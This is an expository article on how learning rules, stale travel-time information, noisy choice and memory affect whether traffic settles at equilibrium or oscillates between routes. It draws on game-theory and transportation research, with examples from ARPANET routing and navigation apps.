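Delays on real roads grow more than proportionally with traffic. Piliouras and colleagues return to multiplicative weights on two identical roads, now with travel times proportional to the p-th power of traffic. They prove that the even split is stable when a is below 2^(p+1)/p and unstable when a is above it.

For p = 1 this formula gives 4, and the threshold for linear travel times was 8, but both numbers describe the same learning rate. Piliouras and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the travel time on a road that carries all the traffic. In the linear case, Chotibut and colleagues multiply it by the change in the time gap when everyone moves from one road to the other, which is twice that travel time. If we instead multiply it by the slope of the gap at equilibrium, the threshold is 8 for every p.

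With delays measured in minutes, the learning rate must be below 2/(pD), where D is the congestion delay at the even split. Suppose two roads each take 17 minutes when empty, and congestion adds a delay that rises as the fourth power of traffic, so p = 4. This delay is 3 minutes at the even split and 48 minutes when everyone takes the same road. The threshold is then 1/6 per minute, slightly below the 0.2 per minute on the example network.

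With travel times this steep (p = 4), route choice can cycle even when the learning rate is below the threshold. At 6% below, a 60/40 start settles at the even split, but a 70/30 start leads to one route's share swinging between 96% and 4%, and the average trip takes 56 minutes instead of 20. Such cycles exist alongside the stable equilibrium at learning rates from about 83% of the threshold up to the threshold. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that small disturbances die out. For p = 1, 2 or 3, cycles appear only when the equilibrium loses its stability.

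Beyond the threshold, almost every starting point leads to the same two-day cycle. As the learning rate grows, the delay approaches 2^p times its equilibrium value, or 16 times for p = 4. Piliouras and colleagues prove that this cycle is regular, although they sometimes call it chaotic.

### Drivers who react differently

One might expect differences among drivers to smooth out the swings, with cautious drivers keeping their routes while impatient ones switch. *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games*, by Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, models these differences with linear travel times and multiplicative weights, giving each type of driver its own effective step a_i and initial preference.

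The model may have hundreds of types, but one number is enough to track it. All drivers see the same travel times, so every type's log odds change each day by −a_i times the same deviation X − b, where X is the total share on road 1. Let s be the sum of these deviations so far. Each type's current probability depends only on its initial preference and on s, and the next day's sum is

s′ = s + X(s) − b.

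Bielawski and colleagues use this to prove convergence. If s rises slightly, the probability of type i falls by at most a_i/4 times the rise, because x(1 − x) is never more than ¼. If every a_i is below 8, X therefore falls by less than twice the rise in s. Each day s gets closer to its resting value, and every type's probability settles.

The same argument works as long as the population average of a_i is below 8. Suppose one driver in ten has an effective step of 40 and the others have a step of 4. The average is 7.6, so traffic settles, although it would cycle if every driver had a step of 40. Drivers with small steps help only by lowering the average.

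Variety also lets people end up with different probabilities of taking road 1. In the homogeneous model, everyone ends up with the probability b. Here only the total share on road 1 has to equal b, and each person's final probability depends on their initial preferences. In one example, the equilibrium share on road 1 is 30%, and the population consists of two equal groups, one of which reacts three times as strongly as the other. The slow group starts with a 20% probability of taking road 1 and the fast group with 60%. If the steps are small, the slow group ends at about 17% and the fast group at about 43%, and neither has any reason to change because both roads take equally long. If both groups had started at 30%, both would have stayed there.

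If the steps grow with their ratio fixed, this equilibrium becomes unstable when they reach about 4.6 and 13.7. Bielawski and colleagues prove that chaos appears at still larger steps if the roads are unequal. They also simulate 999 types with steps between 6 and 42 and again find irregular swings. The responses of different drivers don't cancel out, because all drivers respond to the same news in the same direction.

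Over the long run, the total share on road 1 still averages b, and each road's average travel time still equals its equilibrium value. In simulations of the two-type example with steps of 12.2 and 36.6, the two roads' average travel times converge within 75 days. But each type's average share on road 1 generally differs from its equilibrium share, so a survey of one type of commuter could be misleading even over a long period.

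### Learning rates that shrink

Shrinking the learning rate over time stops the swings, but it has a drawback whose size depends on how fast the rate falls and how strong a guarantee the drivers want.

Piliouras and colleagues estimate how many days it takes to guarantee that average regret is small compared with the equilibrium travel time. On m identical roads with delays of degree p, the travel time on a road that carries everyone is m^p times the equilibrium travel time, and the learning rate has to be small enough for that extreme case. If the rate falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of days, the guarantee takes on the order of m^(2p) days. For ten roads and p = 4, that is 100 million days, or about 270,000 years.

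This figure is a worst case, and traffic may settle long before the guarantee applies. On the two roads with 17 minutes of driving and a fourth-power delay, a learning rate of 1/√n per minute becomes too low to sustain the two-day cycle after about 50 days.

Another drawback of shrinking rates is that drivers who have nearly stopped learning respond slowly when the roads change. Rates of 1/√n and 1/n per minute both stop the oscillation. If roadworks shift the equilibrium of a network like the example network after 1,000 days, drivers with a rate of 1/√n remove nine tenths of the new imbalance in about six days, while drivers with a rate of 1/n take about 260 days.

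Drivers could also base their learning rate on the travel times they have seen instead of the day number. For example, a driver's rate could be 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared time gaps between the roads she has seen so far. Large gaps then lower the rate quickly, and small gaps barely lower it. From 60/40 on the example network, the share on road 1 goes to 36%, 56%, 48% and 51% over the next four days. If demand doubles, every gap doubles and the rate halves, so the shares follow exactly the same path. This rule has no carrying capacity on two roads with linear travel times, but each driver must know the times on both roads.

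If the learning rate has a floor, however small, the network has a carrying capacity again. Drivers might well have such a floor, because a commuter who keeps responding to delays will notice roadworks sooner.

### How large a step is plausible?

All the instability results concern large steps. For multiplicative weights on these networks, a small enough step always leads to equilibrium, so someone who trusts equilibrium forecasts can accept every theorem and still argue that commuters don't react strongly enough for the instability results to apply.

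In their work on regularizers, Bielawski and colleagues argue that it is natural to assume large steps, because the small, carefully tuned rates in the standard theory are chosen for long-run guarantees, while selfish drivers care about their next few trips. They also expect drivers to react more sharply as delays increase, so growing demand should push a network past its threshold.

Stability depends heavily on whether drivers respond to time differences in minutes or in percentages. If they respond to percentages, their learning rate per minute is ρ divided by the current average trip time. On two identical roads with delays of degree p, the equilibrium is then stable at every level of demand if ρ is below 2/p. Drivers don't need to know the total demand to choose such a rate, which weakens the objection by Piliouras and colleagues that safe rates would require global knowledge. The condition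 is strict when delay rises steeply with traffic. For p = 4 and trips that consist almost entirely of delay, a 10% difference between the roads must move fewer than 1.3% of all drivers. A fixed driving time relaxes the condition. On the roads with 17 minutes of driving and 3 of delay, the equilibrium is stable if a 10% difference, or two minutes, moves less than about 8% of all drivers.

Habit can also limit the swings without removing them. Suppose only one driver in ten on the example network reconsiders each day, and those who do take whichever road was faster yesterday, however small the difference. This reaction is as abrupt as possible, so the exact equilibrium is unstable. But at most a tenth of the drivers can move on any day, and the share of drivers on each road ends up alternating between 52.6% and 47.4%. The average trip is less than two seconds longer than at equilibrium.

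## Old information and shared advice

Habit kept the swings small in the last example, but spreading the drivers' decisions over the day would not have stopped the swings. If all drivers rely on the same outdated travel times, they can keep moving gradually from one road to the other well after traffic is evenly split.

### A bulletin board

Fischer and Vöcking's *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (2005) models old information as a bulletin board that lists the travel time on every road and is updated once every T units of time. Each of a very large number of drivers reconsiders their route at random moments, on average once per unit of time, so T is also the average number of times a driver reconsiders between updates. If the board is updated daily and drivers reconsider every ten days on average, T is 0.1.

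Suppose that drivers on two equal roads always take the road that the board lists as faster. Road 1 carries a share H of the traffic, more than half, at the moment of an update. Until the next update the board lists road 2 as faster, so every driver who reconsiders ends up on road 2 and nobody joins road 1. The share on road 1 decays exponentially and reaches H × e^(−T) when the interval ends. If that is below ½, the roads swap roles. The pattern repeats if the new share on road 1 is exactly 1 − H, which gives

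H = 1/(1 + e^(−T)).

Any other uneven start leads to the same cycle, because once the roads begin to swap roles, each update shrinks the error in H by a factor of e^(−T). The table shows the cycle on the example network.

| T | Split at the updates | Time during which the listed road is really the slower one | Extra time per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5/47.5 | 51% | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.5 | 62/38 | 56% | 12 seconds |
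| 1 | 73/27 | 62% | 45 seconds |
| 2 | 88/12 | 72% | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 99/1 | 86% | 6 minutes |

More frequent updates make the swing smaller, but Fischer and Vöcking find that it persists at every update frequency. At an update interval of T = 0.1, the swing is harmless and hardly noticeable. At T = 5, the board is wrong most of the time because nearly everyone has moved to the listed road long before the next update.

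Information can also have a constant age, as when every report takes the same time to arrive. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer, Legner and colleagues, 2020) works out the cycle for this case. When the split reaches ½, drivers don't know it yet and keep leaving road 1 for another T units of time. Road 1's share therefore falls to ½e^(−T) before the flow reverses. With T = 1, the split swings between 82/18 and 18/82. This swing is wider than with the bulletin board, where the information is fresh right after each update.

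### Switching in proportion to the gain

Now suppose that a driver who reconsiders on the slower road switches only with probability k for each minute that the board promises to save her. This is Smith's rule applied to old information. If road 1's share is ½ + d at an update, the listed saving is 40d minutes, and its drivers leave at a rate of 40kd until the next update. The share on road 1 is then

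(½ + d) e^(−40kTd).

For small d, the new deviation from ½ is about (1 − 20kT)d. Traffic therefore settles if kT is below 0.1, and the deviation then shrinks with each update from any starting split. If k is 5% per minute, the maximum under Smith's rule on this network, the board can be up to two time units old. At T = 2, traffic would swing between 88/12 and 12/88 if drivers always switched.

The potential explains the difference. If a share m of all drivers leaves road 1 on the same news, the potential changes by −40dm + 20m², where the second term is the drivers' own effect on travel times. When drivers always switch, m doesn't depend on the size of the gap. At T = 0.1, nearly 5% of all drivers change roads in each interval whether they would save five minutes or five seconds, so close to equilibrium the second term is larger and the potential rises. Under the proportional rule, m shrinks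 along with d. Both terms shrink in proportion to d², and the ratio of the second to the first stays at about 10kT however close traffic is to equilibrium.

According to Fischer and Vöcking, the difficulty of avoiding oscillation in general networks depends on the steepness of the travel times and the greatest age of the information. *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) gives the exact requirement, which is that drivers scale down their switching rate in inverse proportion to the steepest slope multiplied by the update period. On the example network, each road's travel time has a slope of 20 minutes, so the condition above becomes k < 2/(20T). If demand doubles or the board changes half as often, drivers have to react half as strongly. Old information alone does not rule out equilibrium, because drivers can adjust to any finite update period as long as travel times have a limited slope.

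Scherrer and colleagues simulate the proportional rule on two paths whose cost equals their load, with information that is always two time units old. Hosts (the computers that send the traffic) reconsider their path once per time unit, and a parameter μ between 0 and 1 sets how readily they switch. With μ = 0.1 the loads approach each other without crossing, with μ = 0.5 they overshoot and then settle, and with μ = 1 they oscillate indefinitely. These outcomes agree with a standard result on delayed feedback. Near equilibrium, the imbalance shrinks at a rate of μ times its size two time units ago. Such a process settles if μ times the delay is below π/2 (about 1.57), and does so without overshooting if the product is below 1/e (about 0.37). In the three simulations the product is 0.2, 1 and 2.

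### Which routes drivers look at

A cautious rule may be stable but too slow to be useful. On a large network, its speed depends mostly on which alternative route a driver considers switching to. If a trip crosses 20 districts and each has two streets to choose from, there are more than a million routes, and a driver who picks one at random will almost never find the one that would save her time.

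Fischer, Räcke and Vöcking showed in 2006 that drivers can avoid this by sampling each route in proportion to its current traffic, which amounts to imitating a randomly chosen driver. A good route then attracts more drivers, which makes others more likely to find it. As with other kinds of imitation, drivers still have to try a random route occasionally. The three also proved that sampling with fixed probabilities can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

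Fischer proves that under the combined rule, traffic gets close to equilibrium in time polynomial in the desired accuracy and the size of the network's description. Earlier bounds for similar models grew in proportion to the steepest slope, but this one grows only with its logarithm. The elasticity of the travel times limits how fast traffic approaches equilibrium. If every travel time became ten times longer, the slopes would be ten times steeper, but the elasticities would not change.

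### How sharply to respond to an old report

*Information Lags Induce Cycles in Congestion Games* (Hu, 2009) was motivated by a two-lane highway in Wisconsin. Even on long stretches without an exit, the slower lane kept alternating as drivers moved to the lane that had just been faster. In Hu's model, a share q of drivers revises their choice between one report and the next, all using the last report. The information is effectively older if half the drivers revise before the next report than if a tenth do.

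These drivers may follow logit choice, a noisy rule under which the faster road is more likely but not certain. On the example network, a driver who sees a gap of g minutes takes the faster road with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θg)), where θ is her sensitivity. Suppose road 1 is over its half share by a small amount d. The drivers who don't revise preserve (1 − q)d of this excess, and those who do revise put about 10θqd too few drivers on road 1. The next deviation is (1 − q − 10θq)d, and the even split is stable if

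2/q > 1 + 10θ.

| Drivers who revise between reports | Highest stable sensitivity θ | Chance of choosing the faster road when the gap is 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 77% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 99.95% |

With θ = 0.2, for example, traffic swings between 98/2 and 2/98 if everyone revises their route between reports, but settles if only half do. Hu proves that on two equal roads, an unstable even split always gives way to a cycle that repeats every two reports, never to chaos, and that the cycle widens as q rises. As under multiplicative weights, whether traffic settles in a mixed population depends on the drivers' average sensitivity, which is lower when some drivers go against the report.

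Hu extends the two-report cycle to unequal roads, but the result there holds only just past the threshold. On the 70/30 network, if half the drivers revise between reports and always take the road reported as faster, road 1's share cycles through 84%, 42%, 71%, 35% and 68%. The cycle persists when choices are slightly noisy. Road 1's share averages 60% instead of 70%, so road 1 is four minutes faster on average, a gap that would not arise under multiplicative weights.

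Drivers could avoid this cycling by responding weakly, but Hu shows why each driver may not want to. In one example, the narrow road congests four times as easily as the wide one, so the two are equally congested when 80% of drivers take the wide road. Noisy choices leave too many drivers on the narrow road. At the resting point, the wide road would have only 55% of drivers at a low sensitivity (2 in Hu's units) and 69% at a sensitivity of 32. Each driver would gain by choosing the wide road more reliably. But once the average sensitivity passes 17, the resting point is unstable and traffic begins to cycle. Sensitive drivers then do worse, because they switch to the less crowded road just as everyone else arrives there.

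Hu simulates a population in which drivers can switch between sensitivities of 2 and 32 depending on which has served them better. Sensitive drivers multiply until the two-report cycle starts. They then do worse and become fewer, the cycle fades, and high sensitivity becomes an advantage again, so the oscillation comes and goes. This result depends on Hu's assumption that drivers care both about being on the less congested road and about not being surprised by more congestion than the report showed, but in general a driver benefits most from responding sharply when few others do.

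A driver choosing a route is somewhat like a supermarket customer choosing a line. A customer who arrives alone should join the line with the shortest wait. If a hundred customers arrive together and see the same lines, each should care much less about the current lines than about where the other ninety-nine will go. If one aisle has four cash registers and the other has one, about 80% of the group should go to the aisle with four, almost regardless of how many people are already waiting. But a driver who hears a radio report usually doesn't know how many other drivers are responding to it.

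A forecast that allowed for drivers' reactions would also work. Hu proves that the resting point is stable, whatever the delay, if more than half of revising drivers follow a perfect forecast of the next split, because these drivers can anticipate the others' overshoot and compensate for it. *Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem* calls guidance consistent if drivers who have reacted to it then experience the conditions it predicted. Inconsistent guidance can warn of congestion on one road and send so many drivers to a smaller parallel road that the smaller road fills and the original one empties. The forecaster would have to know how many drivers revise and how strongly they respond, and few traffic services know either.

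### Computer networks

The best-known real case is the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. From May 1979, its nodes sent each packet along the path with the lowest total delay, using each link's average delay over the previous ten seconds. Atul Khanna and John Zinky reported in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (1989) that this worked well under light and moderate traffic, but that under heavy load the routes became unstable and wasted capacity. Jonglez and Gaujal write in *Distributed and Adaptive Routing Based on Game Theory* (2017) that the instability left the network close to unusable.

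In bulletin board terms, T was very large. A commuter may keep taking the same road for days after a report, but a node can apply a new report to every packet it sends from then on. Nearly all traffic between two parts of the network could therefore move from one link to another and back as reports came in, as in the last row of the table.

Engineers changed the metric in July 1987 and kept the algorithm that computed the paths. Under light load the new link cost still behaved like a delay, but under heavy load it depended more on capacity. It also had an upper limit and could change only by a limited amount between reports. The upper limit works like a gradual response. If a busy link can count for no more than three idle ones, traffic whose best detour is four links long stays, and only traffic with a short detour leaves. Routing with the new metric did not always find the path with the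 least delay, but routing with the old metric had done so only under light load.

Bad experiences like this long kept load-responsive routing out of general use. *REPLEX* (2006) returns to the idea with a protocol that uses a gradual rerouting rule. Each router splits the traffic for a destination among several neighbouring routers and keeps adjusting the proportions. In Fischer's packet-level simulations with realistic web traffic, the protocol converged quickly and raised throughput. In Jonglez and Gaujal's algorithm, each flow of packets chooses its path using its own measured delays and switches less and less readily over time. Their proof allows outdated measurements but requires them to be unbiased and all flows to have equal packet rates.

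A single operator can install a cautious rule on its own network, but some proposed internet designs would let hosts choose paths across many operators' networks, where nobody can enforce one. Scherrer and colleagues find that selfish hosts would not adopt the proportional rule voluntarily. When all other hosts switch so cautiously that the loads approach each other without crossing, the path that looks less loaded really is less loaded until the loads are equal, so a host that moves to it at once experiences less congestion than those that wait. When the hosts are less cautious and the loads overshoot before they settle, a host can still gain by departing from the rule in other ways. If every host reasons this way, they all return to always switching, and the network oscillates at any information delay.

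They propose two remedies, both of which network operators would have to enforce. The first, FLOSS, requires hosts to register for a path before using it for a fixed interval, and operators drop the packets of unregistered hosts. Hosts already on a path can always renew. Only a limited share of the hosts on the more congested path may move, few enough that the other path does not become the more congested one. If the split is 60/40, operators would let at most one host in six leave the busier path. The interval is longer than the information delay, so everyone knows the current loads before the next round, and no host has a reason to leave the less congested path.

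Under FLOSS, hosts can't leave a path immediately when it fails. The second remedy, CROSS, therefore lets a host get a backup registration by solving a computational puzzle. Solving the puzzle takes more effort than moving to a better path is worth, so only hosts that want a backup in case of failure will do it. At the start of each interval, all hosts choose a path at random with equal probability, and the operators repeat the random choice until the loads are nearly equal. CROSS is more flexible than FLOSS, but it guarantees only approximately equal loads. Scherrer and colleagues prove that under either mechanism, a host does best by complying if the others comply.

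### Navigation apps

Travel-time reports are out of date even when an app sends them instantly. A travel time recorded when a car finishes a 20-minute road reflects conditions from up to 20 minutes earlier, and congestion lengthens this delay. *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes a simulation by Wahle and colleagues of two equivalent routes, in which drivers received the travel time of the last car to finish each route. The travel times oscillated instead of settling at equal values.

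*Obscuring digital route-choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model, in which traffic flows are stable when the information delay is small and oscillate once it passes a critical value. Having fewer vehicles follow the recommendations helps, and so does averaging the information over longer periods, so drivers may be better off with less precise data.

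Apps also let drivers change routes during a trip. In *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020), Gianluca Bianchin and Fabio Pasqualetti model a network in which cars take time to pass through each road and drivers choose again at every junction. If the inflow is constant, traffic that starts at a Wardrop equilibrium stays there, but after a disturbance the rerouting can make traffic densities oscillate. In a later paper, Bianchin and Pasqualetti replace the individual choices with imitation, so that drivers adopt the path preferences of those who travelled before them.

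*Stability Analysis of Transportation Networks with Multiscale Driver Decisions* (2011), by Giacomo Como and co-authors, seems to contradict this. Drivers in its model also react at junctions to the congestion they see, but they update their preferences among paths much less often. If these updates are rare enough, traffic ends up close to the Wardrop equilibrium. In the simulations, traffic converged exactly to a slightly perturbed equilibrium.

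The two results are compatible because they assume that drivers respond at different speeds. If travel times reflect a change in the split only after 20 minutes, the condition for delayed feedback implies that drivers must correct an imbalance at less than about 8% a minute for the split to settle, since 0.08 × 20 is roughly the limit of 1.57. Commuters who revise their habits over weeks are far below that rate, but drivers whose phones redirect them every few minutes could exceed it.

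*Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) criticizes most existing stability proofs for assuming either that routing changes much more slowly than traffic or that drivers' responses have a convenient mathematical form. On modern platforms, recommendations and traffic change at comparable speeds. The paper changes the information drivers receive instead of slowing their route changes. It describes a class of signals, calculated from traffic density, that guarantee an equilibrium with free-flowing traffic and a return to it after small disturbances. The guarantee doesn't cover roads that are already congested, even though most people want advice when roads are congested.

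### How many drivers follow the advice

Suppose roadworks add eight minutes to road 1 of the example network. Drivers without an app don't know about the delay and still split evenly, so road 1 takes 28 minutes and road 2 takes 20. At the new equilibrium, 30% of drivers take road 1 and 70% take road 2. Drivers with an app always take the road it lists as faster, and they reconsider on average once per update (T = 1).

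| Share of drivers with the app | Share on road 1 | Average trip with the app | Average trip without it | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | – | 24 min | 24 min |
| 20% | 40% | 22 min | 24 min | 23.6 min |
| 40% | 30% | 24 min | 24 min | 24 min |
| 100% | swings between 73% and 27% | 24.8 min | – | 24.8 min |

When up to 40% of drivers have the app, its users all end up on road 2 and stay there, because it remains the faster road even after they have all moved. Above 40%, there are enough users to change which road is faster, and the oscillation begins. The average trip is shortest when 20% of drivers have the app, but at that point an uninformed driver would still save two minutes by getting it. That saving disappears only when 40% have it.

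If everybody had the app, a driver who ignored it and tossed a coin would average 24 minutes, almost a minute less than its users. This disadvantage to users would almost disappear if the board changed ten times as often, or if they switched in proportion to the time saved. The advice can also fail without any oscillation. In the study by Ezaki and colleagues, the warned AI agents all received the same message and stayed together on the slower road.

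## Noisy choice and averaging over past days

Traffic swings between routes when many drivers draw the same conclusion from the same travel times. Commuters misjudge travel times in different ways, so when one road is four minutes faster, some switch to it and others stay where they are. They also remember more than one trip, so one bad morning changes their opinion only a little. Noise and memory can each stop an oscillation. But noise also shifts the split at which traffic settles, and memory helps much only if drivers with longer memories react less to the latest trip.

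### Drivers who misjudge travel times

Suppose each driver perceives a road's travel time as the true time plus a personal error, and takes the road that seems faster to her. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the share of drivers on road 1 is

x = 1 / (1 + e^(θ(c₁ − c₂))).

This is the logit choice that Hu's drivers follow. Its sensitivity θ is high when the errors are small. If one of two roads is four minutes faster, 55% of drivers take it at θ = 0.05 per minute and 98% take it at θ = 1 per minute. With any number of roads, each road's share is proportional to e^(−θc), where c is its travel time. The same formula can describe drivers who know the times but deliberately try a slower road now and then.

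The split of traffic between roads stays the same when the travel times it causes lead drivers to choose that split again. Daganzo and Sheffi (1977), in *On Stochastic Models of Traffic Assignment*, defined this stochastic user equilibrium as an extension of Wardrop's criterion. It replaces Wardrop's condition that no driver can save time by switching roads with the condition that no driver thinks she can.

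On the example network, both equilibria split traffic evenly. To separate them, suppose road 2 is longer and takes 15 + 20(1 − x) minutes. The time gap between the roads is then 40(x − 0.625), so the Wardrop equilibrium puts 62.5% of drivers on road 1, and every trip takes 22.5 minutes. With logit choice at θ = 0.05, the equilibrium puts only 54% on road 1. At that split, road 1 takes 20.8 minutes and road 2 takes 24.2. This gap persists because road 1 attracts more than half of drivers only when it is faster.

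Noise can shorten or lengthen the average trip. On this network the average is 22.4 minutes at the noisy resting point, slightly less than at the Wardrop equilibrium, where selfish drivers crowd the shorter road more than a planner would want. On the 70/30 network the Wardrop split already minimizes the average trip, so the same noise, which moves the split to about 57/43, raises the average from 18.4 to 19.1 minutes.

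### Averaging over several days

If all drivers on the example network choose by yesterday's times, traffic settles only if θ is below 0.1, the limit in Hu's model when everyone revises between reports. *The stability of stochastic equilibrium in a two-link transportation network* (Horowitz, 1984) considers three models of how drivers choosing between two roads use their experience from more than one day. Depending on the details, traffic converges to the equilibrium, oscillates around it forever, or settles at volumes that can be far from it. Forecasters at the time had assumed that traffic stays near its equilibrium if there is only one.

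In the version that researchers now use most, each driver keeps a running average of travel times in which the newest day has weight w. If P is the perceived time gap, it changes according to

P′ = (1 − w)P + w × (today's gap).

Near the even split of the example network, drivers who perceive a gap of P choose a split that produces a real gap of about −10θP. The perceived gap is therefore multiplied by 1 − w(1 + 10θ) each day, and traffic settles if

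w(1 + 10θ) < 2.

With w = 1, the limit on θ is again 0.1. With w = 0.2, θ can be as high as 0.9, at which 97% of drivers would take a road they perceive as four minutes faster. The condition is the same as Hu's for a population in which only a share of drivers revises between reports, with w in place of that share. Near equilibrium, a fifth of drivers responding fully to the latest report has the same effect as all drivers giving it a fifth of the weight.

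Habit and memory together do more than either alone. Cantarella and Cascetta (1995), in *Dynamic Processes and Equilibrium in Transportation Networks*, extended the stability analysis from two roads to general networks and included a probability q that a driver reconsiders her route at all on a given day. Traffic settles if either q or w is small enough. On the example network the exact condition is

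10θ < (2/w − 1)(2/q − 1).

If a fifth of the drivers reconsider their route each day, and they give the newest day a fifth of the weight in their average, θ can reach 8.1, nine times the limit for memory alone.

For drivers to come close to the Wardrop equilibrium, θ must be high, but a high θ allows only a narrow range of w. The table shows this for the network whose Wardrop share is 62.5%.

| Sensitivity θ | Share on road 1 at rest | Remaining time gap | Largest stable weight w |
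|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.2% | 3.3 min | any |
| 0.1 | 56.2% | 2.5 min | any |
| 0.5 | 60.4% | 0.8 min | 0.35 |
| 1 | 61.3% | 0.5 min | 0.19 |
| 5 | 62.2% | 0.1 min | 0.04 |

David Watling and Martin Hazelton pointed out in 2003 that the largest stable weight falls to zero as the noise disappears, so averaging can't take traffic to the Wardrop equilibrium by itself. If drivers on two equal roads make no errors, they all take whichever road has the lower average, and everyone ends up changing roads every day, whatever the weight. With w = 0.02 the perceived gap is only 0.2 minutes, but it is the same for every driver, so they all switch. The problem is different when drivers know only their own trips, because their averages differ.

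Drivers can also give new days too little weight. Horowitz's proof of convergence allows the weight on the newest day to change over time, provided that it eventually becomes small enough and that the weights add up to infinity. Suppose drivers with θ = 0.1 start out believing that road 1 of the example network is four minutes slower, and give their first day's experience a weight of 10%, the next 5%, then 2.5% and so on. These weights add up to only 20%. Traffic settles at 43.5% on road 1, and drivers go on believing that road 1 is 2.6 minutes slower, although it is 2.6 minutes faster. Where traffic settles in such cases depends on what drivers believed at the start, as Horowitz found for the non-equilibrium outcomes.

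Real commuters may give very little weight to the newest day. Wu and colleagues fitted the running-average model to vehicle traces from the evening rush hour in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and estimated w at about 0.024 and θ at about 0.39 per minute. Drivers that sensitive would oscillate on the example network if they used only yesterday's times. With the estimated weight, they would remove about 12% of an imbalance each day and never overshoot. The estimates are rough because they come from only three origin-destination pairs.

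### When drivers forget

A driver who keeps a running average gives less weight to her newest trip the longer her memory is. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) studies drivers who instead keep a running total of the travel times on each road. Every day, each driver shrinks her old totals by a fraction σ, the memory loss, and adds the newest times in full. She then makes a logit choice between the roads based on these totals. The model is a simplified form of experience-weighted attraction, the learning model that Ho and Camerer fitted to laboratory games.

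With ℓ for the log odds of road 1, as before, the rule is

ℓ′ = (1 − σ)ℓ − a(x − b).

If σ = 0, nothing is forgotten and this is multiplicative weights. If σ = 1, drivers remember only yesterday and the rule is plain logit choice, with the learning rate λ as the sensitivity. Traffic on two equal roads settles if

a < 4(2 − σ),

so complete forgetting halves the threshold of multiplicative weights from 8 to 4. Bielawski and colleagues prove that a stable resting point attracts every start with traffic on both roads.

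The experience-weighted model and the running-average model have the same equation. The log odds in the running-average model are −θP, which gives σ = w and a = 40θw on the example network, and the condition w(1 + 10θ) < 2 is the same as a < 4(2 − σ). Yet going from one day's memory to a weight of 0.2 raised the limit on θ ninefold, while even a perfect memory only doubles the limit on a. The results differ because a lower w in the running average both lengthens the memory and weakens the reaction to the latest trip, whereas the experience-weighted driver reacts to the latest trip with the full learning rate λ however long her memory is. Most of the stability gained by averaging therefore comes from the weaker reaction, and remembering more days at most doubles the limit on a.

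Without memory loss, the equilibrium is stable at any given a if the two roads are unequal enough, because the threshold 2/(b(1 − b)) has no upper limit. With any memory loss, every equilibrium split is unstable once a is large enough. If drivers remember only yesterday, for example, this happens when a exceeds about 5.9.

However, forgetting makes the instability simpler. If drivers remember only yesterday, traffic that doesn't settle always ends up in a two-day cycle, whatever the equilibrium split. With partial memory loss, the outcome at very large a depends on how unequal the roads are. Bielawski and colleagues prove that almost every start leads to a two-day cycle if b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). Outside this range, there is Li–Yorke chaos. In their simulations with a 40/60 equilibrium, chaos appeared without memory loss, only at a much larger a when σ was 0.25, and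 not at all when σ was 0.5.

In the 70/30 network, nearly everyone takes the same road each day when a is very large. With all drivers on road 2, it is 28 minutes slower than road 1, but with all drivers on road 1, it is only 12 minutes slower than road 2. Drivers with a perfect memory therefore need more than two days on road 1, on average, to balance one day on road 2, so they can't alternate daily. But if they forget enough by the next day that less than 12 of the 28 minutes remain, one day on road 1 sends them back to road 2. This happens when 28(1 − σ) is below 12, which means σ is above a boundary of about 57%.

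In the resulting cycle, all drivers take road 1 every other day, so its average share is 50% rather than the equilibrium share of 70%. Road 1 is eight minutes faster than road 2 on average, but drivers forget too quickly to notice. The average trip takes 30 minutes, compared with 18.4 at equilibrium. With perfect memory, the average times on the two roads are equal even when the dynamics are chaotic.

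### Adding up instead of averaging

Every noisy model with memory loss has a resting point that differs from the Wardrop equilibrium, unless the equilibrium happens to be an even split. The distance is easy to calculate for the experience-weighted drivers. At rest, the time gap between the roads is

c₂ − c₁ = (σ/λ) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

The gap vanishes if σ = 0. Li, Wang and Nie (2024) base a theory of route choice on this case in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*. In their cumulative logit model, drivers make noisy logit choices but value each road by adding up its past travel times instead of averaging them.

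If drivers in the network with the 62.5% equilibrium start at 50/50 with a learning rate of 0.05 per minute, road 1 is 5 minutes faster on the first day, then 2.5, 1.3 and 0.7 minutes faster on the next three days. The total saving approaches 10.2 minutes, at which point logit choice puts 62.5% of drivers on road 1. Both roads then take equally long, so the total stops growing. If drivers averaged their travel times instead of adding them up, the average gap would shrink along with the daily gap, and their preference for road 1 would be too weak to bring its share to 62.5%. With the same sensitivity, the share would settle at 54%.

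This also answers an objection to equilibria in which equally good options have unequal shares. John Harsanyi argued in 1973 that such an equilibrium is unstable, because an indifferent player has no reason to keep to the required probabilities. In the cumulative model, drivers do have a reason, since they still prefer road 1 for the time it saved them on the way to equilibrium.

The difference is clearer when one road is unused at equilibrium. In an example by Li and colleagues, three units of traffic are split among roads that take x₁, x₂ + 1 and x₃ + 2.25 minutes, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of traffic on each. At the Wardrop equilibrium, the first two roads carry 2 and 1 units and take 2 minutes each, and nobody uses the third. When drivers add up each road's times over past days, the third road's total grows by a quarter of a minute more than the others' each day, and its share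 shrinks to zero. If drivers averaged the times instead, with a sensitivity of 0.25, the shares would settle at 41%, 33% and 26%.

Cumulative logit is multiplicative weights with a different explanation. The learning rate λ is the product of two numbers, the sensitivity of the logit choice and a weight η that each driver gives to a new travel time when adding it to the total. What Li and colleagues add is a convergence theorem for whole networks from any start. It holds under either of two conditions:

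- The weight η falls to zero, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity. Weights of 1/n or 1/√n on day n qualify, whatever the sensitivity. If the weights fall faster, the totals stay finite, and even bad routes keep some drivers.
- The weight η is constant, and the learning rate is below 1/(2L), where L measures how steeply route times rise with traffic.

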